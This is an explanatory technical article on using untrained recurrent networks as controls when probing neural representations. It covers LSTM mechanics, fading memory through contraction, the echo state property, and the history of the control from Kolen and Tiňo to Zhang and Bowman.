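# Untrained networks as controls in probing: what random recurrent encoders already represent

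## What is probing, and why compare with an untrained network?

Probing is a way to study what the internal activations of a neural network represent. A researcher runs a trained network on a set of inputs, records the vectors of numbers it computes on the way to its output, and trains a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the inputs from those vectors. Much of this work concerns language. For example, a translation system never receives labels for nouns and verbs, but a probe can test whether its activations distinguish them. An untrained control is the same experiment on a network of the same design whose weights are still at their random starting values. Such a network often gives good probe scores too, so it is hard to know what a good score on the trained network means.

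Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the word "probe" for linear classifiers attached to image networks, and compared them to thermometers. A probe measures the network at one place and must not change what it measures, so the network's weights stay frozen while the probe trains. Researchers now also probe large language models, usually with one linear probe after each layer (*LPASS*, 2025).

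### From a sentence to a vector

An encoder is a network, or part of one, that turns an input sequence into activation vectors. For text, the first step is a word embedding, a table that assigns each word in the vocabulary a fixed vector, often of about 300 numbers. The word "running", for example, has the same vector in every sentence. Developers usually train these tables on large collections of text so that words with similar uses get similar vectors.

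A recurrent encoder takes the word vectors one at a time and updates a hidden state, a vector that depends on everything read so far. In *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén write the update in general form as r(t) = f(x(t), r(t−1)), where x(t) is the current input and r(t−1) is the previous state. The weights determine f, which is the same at every step.

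The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is the most common recurrent encoder in this research. In addition to the hidden state, it keeps a second vector, the cell, as a longer-lasting memory. At each word, it uses the new word vector and the previous hidden state to compute three gates, each a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate multiplies the old cell entry by entry, so a 1 keeps an entry and a 0 erases it. The input gate sets how much of a newly computed candidate is added to the cell, and the output gate sets how much of the cell passes into the new hidden state. Training adjusts the weights used to compute the gates, and a trained LSTM can learn to store, for example, whether a subject is singular or plural until its verb arrives. With small random weights and no bias terms, the gate values stay close to one half for every word.

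An LSTM produces one hidden state per word, but many properties belong to a whole sentence, so probing for them requires a single vector. Pooling turns the hidden states into that vector. In *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) compared keeping only the last hidden state, averaging all the states, and max pooling, which takes the largest value in each dimension across the sentence. They also used bidirectional LSTMs, in which one LSTM reads from left to right, another reads from right to left, and each word's two hidden states are joined together. Averaging hidden states can preserve information about word order that is lost when averaging plain word vectors, because each hidden state already depends on the surrounding words.

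### Reading a part of speech from a hidden state

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, give the example sentence "Soon she was running the office", whose part-of-speech tags are adverb, pronoun, past-tense verb, -ing verb, determiner and noun. To predict the tag for "running", a probe receives only the LSTM's hidden state at that word and returns a probability for each of 45 possible tags. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the correct tag, "-ing verb", more probable, while the LSTM's weights stay frozen. Zhang and Bowman trained their probe on the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text with hand-checked tags, and measured its accuracy on held-out sentences. Their probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units, though many other researchers use a linear probe.

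The word alone does not determine the part of speech here, since "running" is a noun in "running is good for you". A probe that labels the word correctly in both sentences must be using information about the context, which it can only get from the hidden state.

### What a high score can come from

Belinkov (2021) states the usual inference in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method: if the classifier does well, "we say that the model has learned information relevant for the property". This conclusion combines two claims, that a simple classifier can read the property from the network's vectors and that training put the property there. A good score on the trained network supports the first claim but gives no evidence for the second.

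As Alain and Bengio point out, no layer of a network can add information about a label that its input didn't already hold. In symbols, let X be the label, Y the layer's input and Z its output. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is mutual information, the amount of information one variable provides about another. For example, the words of a sentence already carry its tense before an encoder processes them. The encoder can preserve that information, lose it, or rearrange it so that a simple classifier can extract it more easily. A probe score measures how easily the information can be extracted, and several things other than training can contribute to it.

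A probe can get some answers right just from how often each label occurs. If nouns are the most common class in a test text, at three words in ten, a probe that always answers "noun" scores 30 per cent. Researchers report this score as the majority baseline, or they balance the classes so that always giving the same answer does no better than chance.

A probe can also succeed by using information already in the input. "Office" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that recognises the word can tag it without any grammar. Zhang and Bowman therefore computed a lexical baseline by giving each word the tag it carries most often in the training data. Word vectors trained on large corpora reflect not only the word's identity but also features such as tense and number. Natural language is also redundant. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*,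 built a task in which the probe must name the tense of a sentence's main verb. In 95.2 per cent of their test sentences, that tense was also the most common one in the sentence, so a probe can get the answer from an average of word vectors without anything having located the main verb.

The architecture also contributes. In the example above, the hidden state at "running" depends on "was" because the update rule feeds each state into the next, which holds for any weights that do not erase the earlier word. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) states that the biases of the recurrent design are the only structure about language in a sentence encoder of this kind before training. The encoder's size is also part of its architecture. *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) cites Thomas Cover's 1965 result that patterns mapped nonlinearly into a high-dimensional space are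 more likely to be linearly separable than in a low-dimensional one. An encoder that expands 300-dimensional word vectors into 4,096-dimensional sentence vectors may help a linear probe for this reason alone.

Lastly, the probe itself learns from labelled examples. With enough parameters and data, it may learn the task instead of revealing what the encoder has done. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes this confound, particularly for larger probes. To test for it, Hewitt and Liang (2019), whose work Belinkov reviews, replaced the real labels with random ones, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising, and compared its scores on the real and random tasks. Zhang and Bowman suspected that, with untrained LSTMs, the probe works out the neighbouring words from the hidden state and memorises the tags that go with each combination. This requires both an architecture that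 preserves the neighbouring words and a probe with enough data to memorise the combinations, so the contributions of the architecture and the probe are not simply additive.

### What the untrained control removes

The control uses the same labels, sentences, architecture and type of probe, but the encoder is untrained. The trained–untrained gap is the score on the trained encoder minus the score on the untrained one. Label frequencies and architecture are the same in both experiments, so they cannot produce a gap by themselves.

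The effect of word vectors cancels out of the gap between a trained and an untrained encoder only if both use the same vectors. Conneau and colleagues (2018) gave every encoder the same pre-trained vectors and kept them fixed during training, so their gap reflects the encoder alone. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM also had random word vectors, so their gap includes the effect of training on the embedding table. Both designs are legitimate, but they answer different questions, so readers comparing gaps across papers need to check which design each paper used.

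Both experiments use the same type of probe and the same labelled data, but each trains its own copy of the probe, and the two copies may succeed in different ways. One might use a grammatical distinction that the trained encoder has made easy to find, while the other memorises word combinations that the random encoder merely preserved. If the two copies score equally, subtracting one score from the other gives zero despite this difference. A small gap is therefore weaker evidence that training did nothing than it first appears.

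An untrained encoder may do well because of the labels, the words, the architecture or the probe. Separating these causes takes majority and lexical baselines, along with simpler random encoders. One such encoder is BOREP, the bag of random embedding projections, which Wieting and Kiela define as word vectors multiplied by a single random matrix and then pooled. It has the size of a large encoder but ignores word order. Even with a control, a probe can find a property in the activations that plays no part in the network's own predictions, as Belinkov stresses. To learn whether the network uses the property, researchers have to intervene on the activations and observe how the output changes.

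### Bias before training and bias during it

People use the "bias" or "prior" of an architecture to mean two different things. Architectural bias, as Tiňo and colleagues use the term, is organisation that the hidden states show before any training. In recurrent networks with small random weights, it arises from contraction, which means that each update shrinks the difference between any two states, so recent inputs weigh most. Learning bias is an architecture's tendency to learn some solutions more readily than others. *The Role of Learning and Development in Language* describes this kind of bias when it lists a network's configuration among the constraints on what it can learn. Its example is that recurrent networks capture the processing of words in sentences better than networks in which earlier states have no effect on later ones.

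An architecture can have architectural bias without learning bias, or the reverse. Two designs might give equally poor probe scores before training but learn quite different representations from the same training. That difference would be learning bias, which no untrained control could detect. Conneau and colleagues (2018) use "prior" for both kinds of bias. They infer from an untrained encoder's scores that its architecture must contain good priors for representing sentences, which is a claim about architectural bias. They also say that the architecture's prior shapes the embeddings, because different encoders trained on the same objective produced embeddings with different linguistic properties, which is evidence of learning bias.

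### What it would mean to mimic learned structure

The claim that an untrained network "mimics" a trained one is similarly loose. In its weakest sense, it means that a probe can recover the same property, such as the tag of "running", from either network's hidden state. Ordinary probe scores measure only this. A linear probe needs only a few directions in a space of perhaps a thousand dimensions, so two encoders may get similar scores even if their states have little else in common.

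A stronger claim is that the trained and untrained networks arrange their states similarly. In the example, the hidden states for -ing verbs might lie close together in both networks, or the untrained network might group its states by something else, such as the last two words. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a reason to look at this geometry rather than the weights, which is that reordering the neurons changes the weights but not the algorithm the network carries out. Testing for similar arrangement means comparing distances or clusters among states, for which a probe's accuracy is a poor substitute.

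The most demanding sense is that the network generalises as a trained one does to inputs unlike those in the labelled data, such as longer sentences or words that the probe never saw with a tag. An untrained encoder has no meaningful output of its own, so the researcher has to fit a readout on top and test the two together. A probe that decodes familiar material well may still fail this test, particularly if it got its score by memorising.

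### Where the control came from

The practice began with small recurrent networks and artificial grammars. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained a network on strings from a finite-state grammar, a diagram of nodes joined by arrows that each emit a letter. After 60,000 strings, they grouped the hidden states by similarity and matched the groups to the nodes of the grammar. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, objected to attributing such groups to training. He noted that a 1988 report by Servan-Schreiber's group contained a cluster diagram from before training, and he repeated the analysis on networks with random weights. Christiansen and Chater made this comparison part of their method in *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance* (1999), analysing a network's internal representations before and after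 training.

In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková argued that anyone who wants to know how much a recurrent network has learned should always compare it with predictive models extracted from the network before training. They called these "null" base models.

Reservoir computing arrived at the same setup for engineering reasons. Its practitioners feed a sequence into a fixed random network, the reservoir, and train only a linear readout on its states. Formally, the reservoir is an untrained encoder and the readout is a probe. The best-known recurrent version is Herbert Jaeger's echo state network of 2001, whose random weights are scaled so that the influence of old inputs fades. Wieting and Kiela trace the general idea of fixed random weights back to perceptrons of 1961. A reservoir's designer tunes the random part to get the best predictions,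 whereas a control should match the trained network as it was at the start of training.

In language research, the control first appeared in 2017, when Conneau and colleagues included an untrained bidirectional LSTM with max pooling in a table of the sentence encoders they evaluated. The following year, Conneau, Kruszewski and their colleagues tested untrained versions of three encoder designs on ten probing tasks, and Zhang and Bowman applied the control to the hidden states of single words. Zhang and Bowman named reservoir computing as the tradition behind their method but cited neither Kolen nor Tiňo, so language researchers seem to have reinvented the control largely without drawing on the earlier argument about its purpose.

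## Why does a recurrent network with random weights keep information about its input?

The recurrent update carries earlier words into later states even without training. With random weights, two different inputs almost never lead to exactly the same state, so the states keep information about the input. If the weights are also small, inputs that end in the same way produce states that lie close together. This property and the limits on what an untrained encoder can hold both follow from a short mathematical argument.

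### How shared endings bring states together

Take a network that reads symbols from a finite alphabet, and write f_s(r) for the state that follows r when the network reads the symbol s. Tiňo and colleagues assume that every symbol's update is a contraction with a factor C, where 0 ≤ C < 1. For any two states x and y and any symbol s, this means

|f_s(x) − f_s(y)| ≤ C · |x − y|.

Now take two histories that begin differently but end with the same n symbols, and let x and y be the states just before the shared ending. After the first shared symbol, the two states are at most C · |x − y| apart. The second shared symbol contracts that distance again, to at most C² · |x − y|, and after n symbols it is at most Cⁿ · |x − y|. Since x and y cannot be further apart than the diameter D of the whole state space, the final states satisfy

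distance ≤ Cⁿ · D.

If the network has N units with outputs between 0 and 1, the state space is a cube with diameter √N. For 1,000 units and C = 0.5, the bound is about 1 after five shared symbols and about 0.03 after ten. The states therefore form nested clusters: those reached by histories ending in "b" lie in one region, those reached by histories ending in "ab" lie in a smaller region inside it, and so on.

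The same inequality explains why old input fades. Suppose one copy of the network has read a long sequence, while another copy started afresh and read only the last L symbols. Their states differ by at most C^L · D, so when L is large, the earlier symbols have little effect on the state.

Whether a network contracts depends on its weights. For a simple recurrent network with the update h(t) = tanh(W h(t−1) + U x(t)), Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, give the condition for contraction that the norm of W must be below 1. The norm is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector, and tanh cannot increase distances because its slope never exceeds 1. The logistic function has a maximum slope of 1/4, so with it the norm only has to be below 4. Tiňo and colleagues used logistic networks of 16 units with starting weights between −0.5 and 0.5. A random matrix like this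 has a norm of a little over 2, so these networks contract before training. Hammer and Tiňo (2003), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, proved more generally that small weights and a squashing activation function make the update a contraction.

Random weights also keep different inputs apart. Contraction alone doesn't preserve information, since an update that sent every state to zero would satisfy the inequality and erase the input. Tiňo and colleagues argue that, with a nonlinear function such as tanh, different sequences of the same length lead to different states for almost every choice of weights.

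### An example with one unit

The simplest contracting network in that work averages its old state with the new input. With equal weights, the update is

r(t) = 0.5 r(t−1) + 0.5 x(t).

If "a" is 0, "b" is 1 and the state starts at 0.5, the string "aab" moves the state to 0.25, then 0.125, then 0.5625. The state ends at 0.6875 for "bab" and at 0.3125 for "aba".

| String | Final state |
|---|---|
| aaa | 0.0625 |
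| baa | 0.1875 |
| aba | 0.3125 |
| bba | 0.4375 |
| aab | 0.5625 |
| bab | 0.6875 |
| abb | 0.8125 |
| bbb | 0.9375 |

The strings "aab" and "bab" share their last two symbols, so their states can be at most 0.5² × 1 = 0.25 apart, and the actual distance is 0.125. The strings "aab" and "aba" contain the same letters in a different order, so averaging their letters would give identical results, but their states are 0.25 apart.

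A threshold at 0.5 recovers the last symbol of every string, but no single threshold recovers either of the other two symbols for all eight strings. The middle symbol runs a, a, b, b, a, a, b, b down the table, so the best threshold gets six strings right. For the first symbol, the best threshold gets five right. The unit still holds information about all three symbols because each string has its own state. A probe that could divide the line into eight intervals would recover them all, but a linear probe cannot fully recover the first two.

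### Why more units make older symbols readable

A second unit, u(t) = x(t), holds only the current symbol. Subtracting half of it from the first unit gives r(t) − 0.5 u(t) = 0.5 r(t−1), which is half the previous state. A threshold at 0.25 on this value recovers the middle symbol for all eight strings. A linear probe can therefore read the middle symbol from two units in which the input fades at different rates. The units in a large random network differ in this way without being designed to.

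*Memory of Recurrent Networks* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2024) shows that, with uncorrelated random input, a network of N linear units with random weights almost surely has a total memory capacity of N, the highest possible. The memory capacity at delay τ is the share of the variance of the input τ steps ago that the best linear readout can recover from the current state. Total capacity is the sum of these shares over all delays, so a network of 100 units holds the equivalent of 100 past inputs.

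Many published simulations had disagreed with this figure because of numerical error, according to Ballarin and colleagues. An input from τ steps ago enters the state multiplied by the τ-th power of the weight matrix. Calculations with these powers are unstable because the traces of old inputs become very small and point in nearly the same direction. A probe on a real encoder has limited precision and a limited number of labelled examples, so it will recover much less than the theory allows.

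Gallicchio and Micheli (2010), in *A Markovian Characterization of Redundancy in Echo State Networks by PCA*, measured how small the traces become. They fed random sequences of ten symbols to an untrained network of 100 tanh units, scaled so that the norm of its weight matrix was 0.3, and computed the principal components of the states, which are the directions along which the states vary most. The first component followed the last symbol almost linearly, the second followed the symbol before it, and so on to the fourth component and fourth-last symbol. On their plots, the range of the fourth component is about 1/250 that of the first. A linear probe would need very large weights to use the fourth component, and the usual penalty on large weights discourages this.

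Linear units also prevent a linear probe from detecting whether the last two symbols are the same. Their states are weighted sums of past inputs, and so is anything the probe computes from them. No threshold on such a sum can put "aa" and "bb" on one side and "ab" and "ba" on the other. A nonlinear unit that responds to the two symbols jointly solves this problem. Grammar often depends on such combinations, as the tagging of "running" shows.

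For an alphabet of A symbols, Tiňo and colleagues show that A^L random nonlinear units are almost surely enough for a linear readout to compute any function of the last L positions. This is eight units for the example above, but 100 million for two consecutive words from a vocabulary of 10,000. The proof also assumes that the symbols' input vectors are linearly independent, which is impossible for 10,000 word vectors of 300 numbers each. The result therefore can't explain on its own why random encoders of a few thousand units do well on language. A more likely reason is that most probing labels depend on coarse features of a few words, which the word vectors already express.

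### Cover's theorem and the effect of width

Wieting and Kiela cite Cover's theorem, a result on nonlinear mappings into many dimensions, in favour of wide encoders. The theorem rests on a count of the ways to divide n points into two groups. If the points have no special alignment, a linear classifier in d dimensions can produce every division when n is at most d + 1, and exactly half of them when n is 2(d + 1). These limits are 301 and 602 points for 300-dimensional vectors, and 4,097 and 8,194 for 4,096-dimensional vectors.

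A probe on a wide encoder can fit any labels, even random ones, if the labelled set is small. But 4,096 dimensions are far too few to fit arbitrary labels for 100,000 sentences, so a high score on a set that large requires some regular relation between the vectors and the labels. Greater width makes such a relation easier for a linear probe to find but does not create it.

The theorem also requires the mapping to be nonlinear. Multiplying 300-dimensional vectors by a 4,096-by-300 matrix produces 4,096-dimensional vectors, but they all lie in a 300-dimensional subspace, so a linear probe cannot separate anything it could not separate using the original vectors. BOREP, which randomly projects word vectors, has this limitation when it only averages the projected vectors. Max pooling, or setting negative values to zero, makes the mapping nonlinear. A random LSTM is nonlinear because of its gates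 and tanh functions.

Wieting and Kiela tested the effect of width by varying their random encoders from 512 to 24,576 dimensions across ten sentence classification and similarity tasks. Scores mostly rose with width. On a task that classifies questions by answer type, increasing the width from 4,096 to 24,576 dimensions raised the random LSTM's score from 86.5 to 88.4 per cent and a random echo state network's from 87.9 to 92.2. On a few tasks, such as rating the similarity of two sentences, the widest encoders seemed to overfit. They also used a random projection to expand a trained LSTM encoder's vectors to 24,576 dimensions, but its score on the question task barely changed, from 90.8 to 90.6 per cent. At that width, its lead over the random LSTM was smaller, and the random echo state network scored higher than it did.

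The benefit of width also levels off in simpler settings. Gallicchio and Micheli found that the states of a 100-unit network varied in far more directions than those of a 10-unit network, while an 800-unit network differed little from a 500-unit one. They also found that stronger contraction leaves fewer useful directions, because all the units then respond mainly to the last symbol.

### How fast input fades in an untrained LSTM

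In an LSTM, the forget gate controls most of the fading, because the cell's contents are multiplied by the gate's value at every step. Fioratti, Marcaccioli and Casola (2026), in *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that when the state and the input are zero, each gate equals σ(b), the logistic function of its bias b. With a bias of zero, the gate equals one half, so after five steps at that value 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, of the original contribution remains.

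Many developers start the forget bias higher. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, cite earlier advice to set it to 1 or 2, which makes a large difference over a sentence:

| Forget bias | Gate value | Left after 5 steps | Left after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 21% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 53% | 28% |

A forget gate with value f has a decay period of 1/(1 − f), which equals 1 + exp(b) for a forget bias of b, according to *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019). The period is 2 steps for a bias of 0, 3.7 for a bias of 1 and 8.4 for a bias of 2. Tallec and Ollivier proposed drawing a different forget bias for each unit, so that decay periods range from 2 steps up to the longest dependency the developer expects in the data. An untrained LSTM with such biases holds some inputs for a very long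 time. The networks in two papers on "an untrained LSTM" may therefore hold inputs for quite different lengths of time.

These figures assume that the gates stay at their resting values. Words move the gates, but only slightly when the weights are small. Wieting and Kiela drew the weights of their random LSTMs uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d, where d is the number of hidden units. With 2,048 units and a word vector of norm 5, the word typically shifts the input to a forget gate by about 0.06, which leaves the gate between roughly 0.48 and 0.52.

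Input also persists by a second route, because the hidden state feeds into the next candidate. Fioratti and colleagues include this route by approximating the update near the zero state. With all biases at zero, one step multiplies the state by the matrix ½I + (g/4)U, where I is the identity matrix, U is a random matrix whose eigenvalues fill a disc of radius 1, and the gain g sets the scale of the recurrent weights. The slowest-fading direction therefore keeps a fraction ½ + g/4 of its size at each step. Weights between −1/√d and 1/√d correspond to a gain of about 0.58, so this fraction is about 0.64, and 11 per cent remains after five steps, compared with 3 per cent without this route. At a gain of 2, the fraction reaches 1 and the fading stops. In simulations, Fioratti and colleagues found that the behaviour changed from fading to chaotic at the same gain.

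*Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) summarises analyses in which the forget gate still largely determines an LSTM's time scale under conditions more general than small random weights.

Pooling offsets much of the fading in sentence vectors. Each word strongly influences the hidden state at its own position, so an average or maximum over all positions includes every word, however early it came. Fading matters more for a probe that reads only the last state or must label a word from distant context.

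### Does the starting state stop mattering?

Researchers on echo state networks call the condition that old influences die out the echo state property. A network has this property if its entire past input determines its current state, whatever state it started from. *Re-Visiting the Echo State Property* (Yildiz, Jaeger and Kiebel, 2012) gives an equivalent definition, in which two copies of the network that start in different states and receive the same input must converge at a rate that holds for all permitted inputs. Contraction guarantees the property, but a network can have it without contracting at every step.

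In practice, designers usually draw a random weight matrix and rescale it until its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. For a linear network without input, this ensures that the state eventually shrinks to zero. It does not ensure that the state shrinks at every step, and in a nonlinear network the difference can matter. Yildiz and colleagues constructed a network of two tanh units with the weight matrix

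[ 0, 10 ; −0.012, 1.1 ],

which has a spectral radius of 0.977. States near zero do return to zero. From further away, the weight of 10 pushes the first unit to the flat end of the tanh function, and the network settles permanently near (0.999, 0.438) or its mirror image, depending on where it began.

The rule can also fail in the opposite direction. The one-unit network x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + 1) has a spectral radius of 2, yet it converges to about 0.995 from every starting point. The constant input holds the unit on the flat part of the tanh curve, where differences between states shrink. Keeping the norm of the weight matrix below 1 guarantees the echo state property, but Yildiz and colleagues note that designers rarely use this condition because traces of the input then fade very quickly. Jaeger (2020), in *Erratum note for the techreport, The "echo state" approach*, corrected one of the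 supposedly equivalent conditions for this property in his 2001 report, which was too weak.

A spectral radius below 1 is still a good working rule for large random networks. *The spectral radius remains a valid indicator of the echo state property* reports large-scale experiments that support this rule for large networks with zero input and zero bias. The counterexample above depends on one weight being hundreds of times larger than another, which is very unlikely with random weights from the same narrow range.

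Wieting and Kiela considered it unclear whether random LSTMs have the echo state property. Miller and Hardt provide a sufficient condition for an LSTM to contract over several steps, but it is too strict to help here. With forget gates at one half, the condition requires the absolute values in each row of the forget gate's recurrent matrix to add up to less than 0.25, and in a random LSTM of 2,048 units they add up to about 23. A gain of 0.58 is, however, far below the threshold of 2 given by Fioratti and colleagues, and their simulated networks below that threshold returned to zero without input. This makes the echo state property likely at the usual scale of weights, but does not prove it for networks that are reading text.

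A longer memory is not always better. Fioratti and colleagues trained only a linear readout on random LSTMs to predict a standard chaotic time series, and got the lowest test error close to the threshold. Beyond it, the training error kept falling towards zero while the test error rose. In the chaotic range, tiny differences between histories grow into large differences between states, so a readout can memorise each history but cannot generalise to similar ones. Yildiz and colleagues doubt that networks near such a threshold have any general advantage, and cite a comparison in which the best spectral radius was below 1 for every task.

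### What fading memory cannot supply

A contracting network has bounded memory. Miller and Hardt calculate how many recent inputs determine its state to any chosen precision. In the one-unit example, the last seven symbols determine the state to within 0.01. A network without recurrence could therefore compute the state to the same precision from a sliding window of seven symbols.

This limit does not matter for every task. Miller and Hardt trained LSTMs with and without a constraint that forced them to contract. Both versions predicted the next notes of Bach chorales equally well. On Wikipedia text, the constraint raised perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, from 95.7 to 113.2. Much of what these networks learned therefore requires only fading memory, though word prediction benefited from going beyond it.

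Untrained networks also cannot count. In the example network, a run of n "b"s from the start gives the state 1 − 0.5ⁿ⁺¹. Five and six "b"s give 0.984 and 0.992, but the states after twenty and twenty-one differ by less than a millionth. An LSTM can count if its forget gate stays at 1 and each relevant symbol adds a fixed amount to the cell, but random weights near zero do not produce this. Strings with nested dependencies need similarly unlimited storage. Tiňo and colleagues found that trained networks clearly outperformed prediction machines built from untrained ones on an artificial language with such dependencies.

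For language, the most serious limitation is probably that an untrained network doesn't select which words to keep. In "The keys to the old cabinet are", the verb must agree with "keys", five words earlier. By the time an untrained LSTM with zero biases reads "are", its cell retains about 3 per cent of what it stored at "keys" and 50 per cent of what it stored at "cabinet". A linear probe could learn to give extra weight to the word five steps back, but in "The keys are" the subject is only one step back. The right word depends on the structure of the sentence, while the untrained network weights words almost entirely by recency.

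Tallec and Ollivier show that a recurrent network can adapt to uniformly slower sequences by forgetting at a constant rate, but it needs gates that respond to the input to handle irregular delays. The gates of an untrained LSTM hardly respond to the words, so the network must be trained before it can adjust its forgetting to the input.

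## Do the states of an untrained recurrent network resemble the states of a grammar?

An untrained recurrent network groups histories by their most recent symbols, because contraction brings the states of histories with the same ending together, while a grammar groups histories by what can follow them. For some grammars the two groupings are nearly the same, so an untrained network can look as if it had learned the grammar. Researchers ran into this problem when they began treating clusters of hidden states as the states of an automaton.

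### Reading clusters as automaton states

A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and moves from one to another as it reads each symbol. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* starts from the standard definition that two states are the same if and only if they give the same outputs for every possible future input.

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, reported that a network trained to predict the next letter can become a perfect recogniser for a finite-state grammar. Their example was the Reber grammar, which psychologists had used to study implicit learning. They found clusters of network states that matched the grammar's nodes, and within these clusters, subgroups for the different paths to each node. For example, the cluster for node 5 contained states reached by strings ending in VV, PS and XS, even though the string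 is complete at that node and the same thing follows in every case.

Other researchers used such clusters to extract working automata. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth observed in *Self-clustering recurrent networks* that trained second-order networks, which multiply inputs by states, tend to form discrete clusters. They then designed networks that produce a discrete automaton directly.

To show that such clusters need no training, Kolen drew the weights of a two-unit network from a standard normal distribution, ran the Reber strings of up to eight letters through it, and clustered the states. The states for strings with the same last two letters clustered together. In the Reber grammar, the last two letters determine the current node (a string ending in TS is at node 1, for example, and one ending in XS is at node 5), so each small cluster matched a single node. Kolen concluded that the clustering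 "comes for free".

Kolen's cluster diagram still differs from that of the trained network in how the small clusters combine. In the random network, XS sits beside TS because both end in S, and VV sits with the other strings ending in V. In the trained network, XS and VV belong to the same cluster. Training had brought together strings that end differently but allow the same continuations, which contraction does not do. Kolen answered that a readout can always give several separate regions the same label, and suggested that training mostly adjusts this mapping from states to outputs. But then the readout has to merge the regions, and a linear readout often cannot.

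In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen raised two more objections to extracting automata. He started a network of three tanh units from 1,000 states within a ball of radius 0.01, and within about 50 steps they had spread over the network's full range of states. An automaton extracted from this network would seem to move at random, although the network is deterministic. This cannot happen in an untrained network with small weights, because contraction brings nearby states closer together. The other objection applies to any network. Kolen imagined recording the position of a rotating point at regular intervals. If the observer divides the circle into left and right, the records form a context-free language. If the observer divides it into three regions, they form a context-sensitive language, which is more complex. The apparent complexity of the system therefore depends partly on how the researcher divides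 its states.

In *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance*, Christiansen and Chater studied networks meant for recursive languages. According to Tiňo and colleagues, Christiansen and Chater applied discriminant analysis, a statistical method for separating labelled groups, to the hidden states and found some useful organisation before training, which they named "architectural bias" but did not explain.

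### Building a predictor from an untrained network

In 2004, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková supplied the explanation by contraction and also measured how useful the clusters are for prediction. They built what they called a neural prediction machine, which keeps a network's state updates but replaces its output layer with a table of counts. Tiňo and colleagues constructed it as follows:

1. Run the training sequence through the network, with its weights fixed, and save every hidden state.
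2. Divide the saved states into at most 300 regions with k-means clustering, which assigns each state to the nearest of a set of centres.
3. Run the sequence again and count which symbol comes next after each visit to a region.
4. Turn the counts into probabilities. For an alphabet of A symbols, the probability of a symbol that followed N of a region's n visits is (1/A + N)/(1 + n). The added terms keep the probability of a symbol that never occurred there above zero.

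Suppose there are four symbols and the network visits a region nine times. If "1" follows six of those visits, its probability in that region is 6.25/10, or 0.625. To predict a new sequence, the machine runs the network on it, finds the region of the current state and looks up that region's probabilities. This works equally well for trained and untrained networks. It also avoids part of Kolen's criticism of extracted automata, because the states still change according to the network's continuous dynamics.

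Tiňo and colleagues compared these machines with Markov models, which predict the next symbol from the last few. A model that always uses the last L symbols needs up to A^L contexts for an alphabet of A symbols, or 1,024 when A is 4 and L is 5. A variable-length Markov model needs fewer because it adds an earlier symbol to a context only if this changes the predicted probabilities enough.

Contexts of varying length arise differently in an untrained network. When many histories share a long ending, their states lie close together, and k-means places more centres where states are dense. The machine therefore uses long contexts where long endings are common, whether or not the extra symbols improve prediction.

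The measure of error was the normalised negative log-likelihood on a test sequence of m symbols,

NNL = −(1/(m−1)) · Σ log_A P(next symbol | history).

With logarithms to base A, perfect prediction scores 0 and giving every symbol equal probability scores 1. With four symbols, a score of 0.5 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual next symbols was one half.

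### A laser and a recursive language

Tiňo and colleagues took their first test sequence from a laser in a chaotic regime. They converted 10,000 successive changes in the laser's activity into four symbols, for large and small rises and falls, and used 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. The next symbol in such a sequence depends mostly on recent ones, but how many of them matter varies along the sequence.

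The other sequence came from an artificial language with three rules: R → 1R3, R → 2R4 and R → nothing. These rules produce strings such as 122443, in which each 1 in the first half matches a 3 in the second, each 2 matches a 4, and the pairs are nested. The training and test sequences each contained 1,000 strings of 2 to 20 symbols.

These are the errors for networks of 16 hidden units, averaged over ten runs:

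| Model | Laser | Recursive language |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-length Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Prediction machine, untrained network | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Prediction machine, trained network | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Trained network's own output | 0.14 | 0.52 |

On the laser sequence, the untrained network did slightly better than the Markov model and achieved about 97 per cent of the trained network's improvement over equal probabilities. Training still reduced the remaining error by nearly a fifth, from 0.17 to 0.14. A researcher who had seen only the trained network's score would have credited training with nearly all of the performance.

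For the recursive language, even a good predictor makes errors, because the end of a string's first half is unpredictable. The first symbol is 1 or 2 with equal probability, which adds log₄ 2 = 0.5 to the error. After that, three symbols are possible at each step until the second half begins, and each step adds log₄ 3 ≈ 0.79 if the three are equally likely. The rest of the string follows with certainty. A string of 2n symbols therefore has a total error of 0.5 + 0.79n. For the average length of about 6.2 symbols, this is 0.477 per symbol, which Tiňo and colleagues took as the lowest attainable error.

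The untrained machine was 0.20 above this floor and the trained network was 0.04 above it, so training removed almost four-fifths of the avoidable error. The Markov model was 0.14 above the floor, so the trained network did much better than a memory of recent symbols allows.

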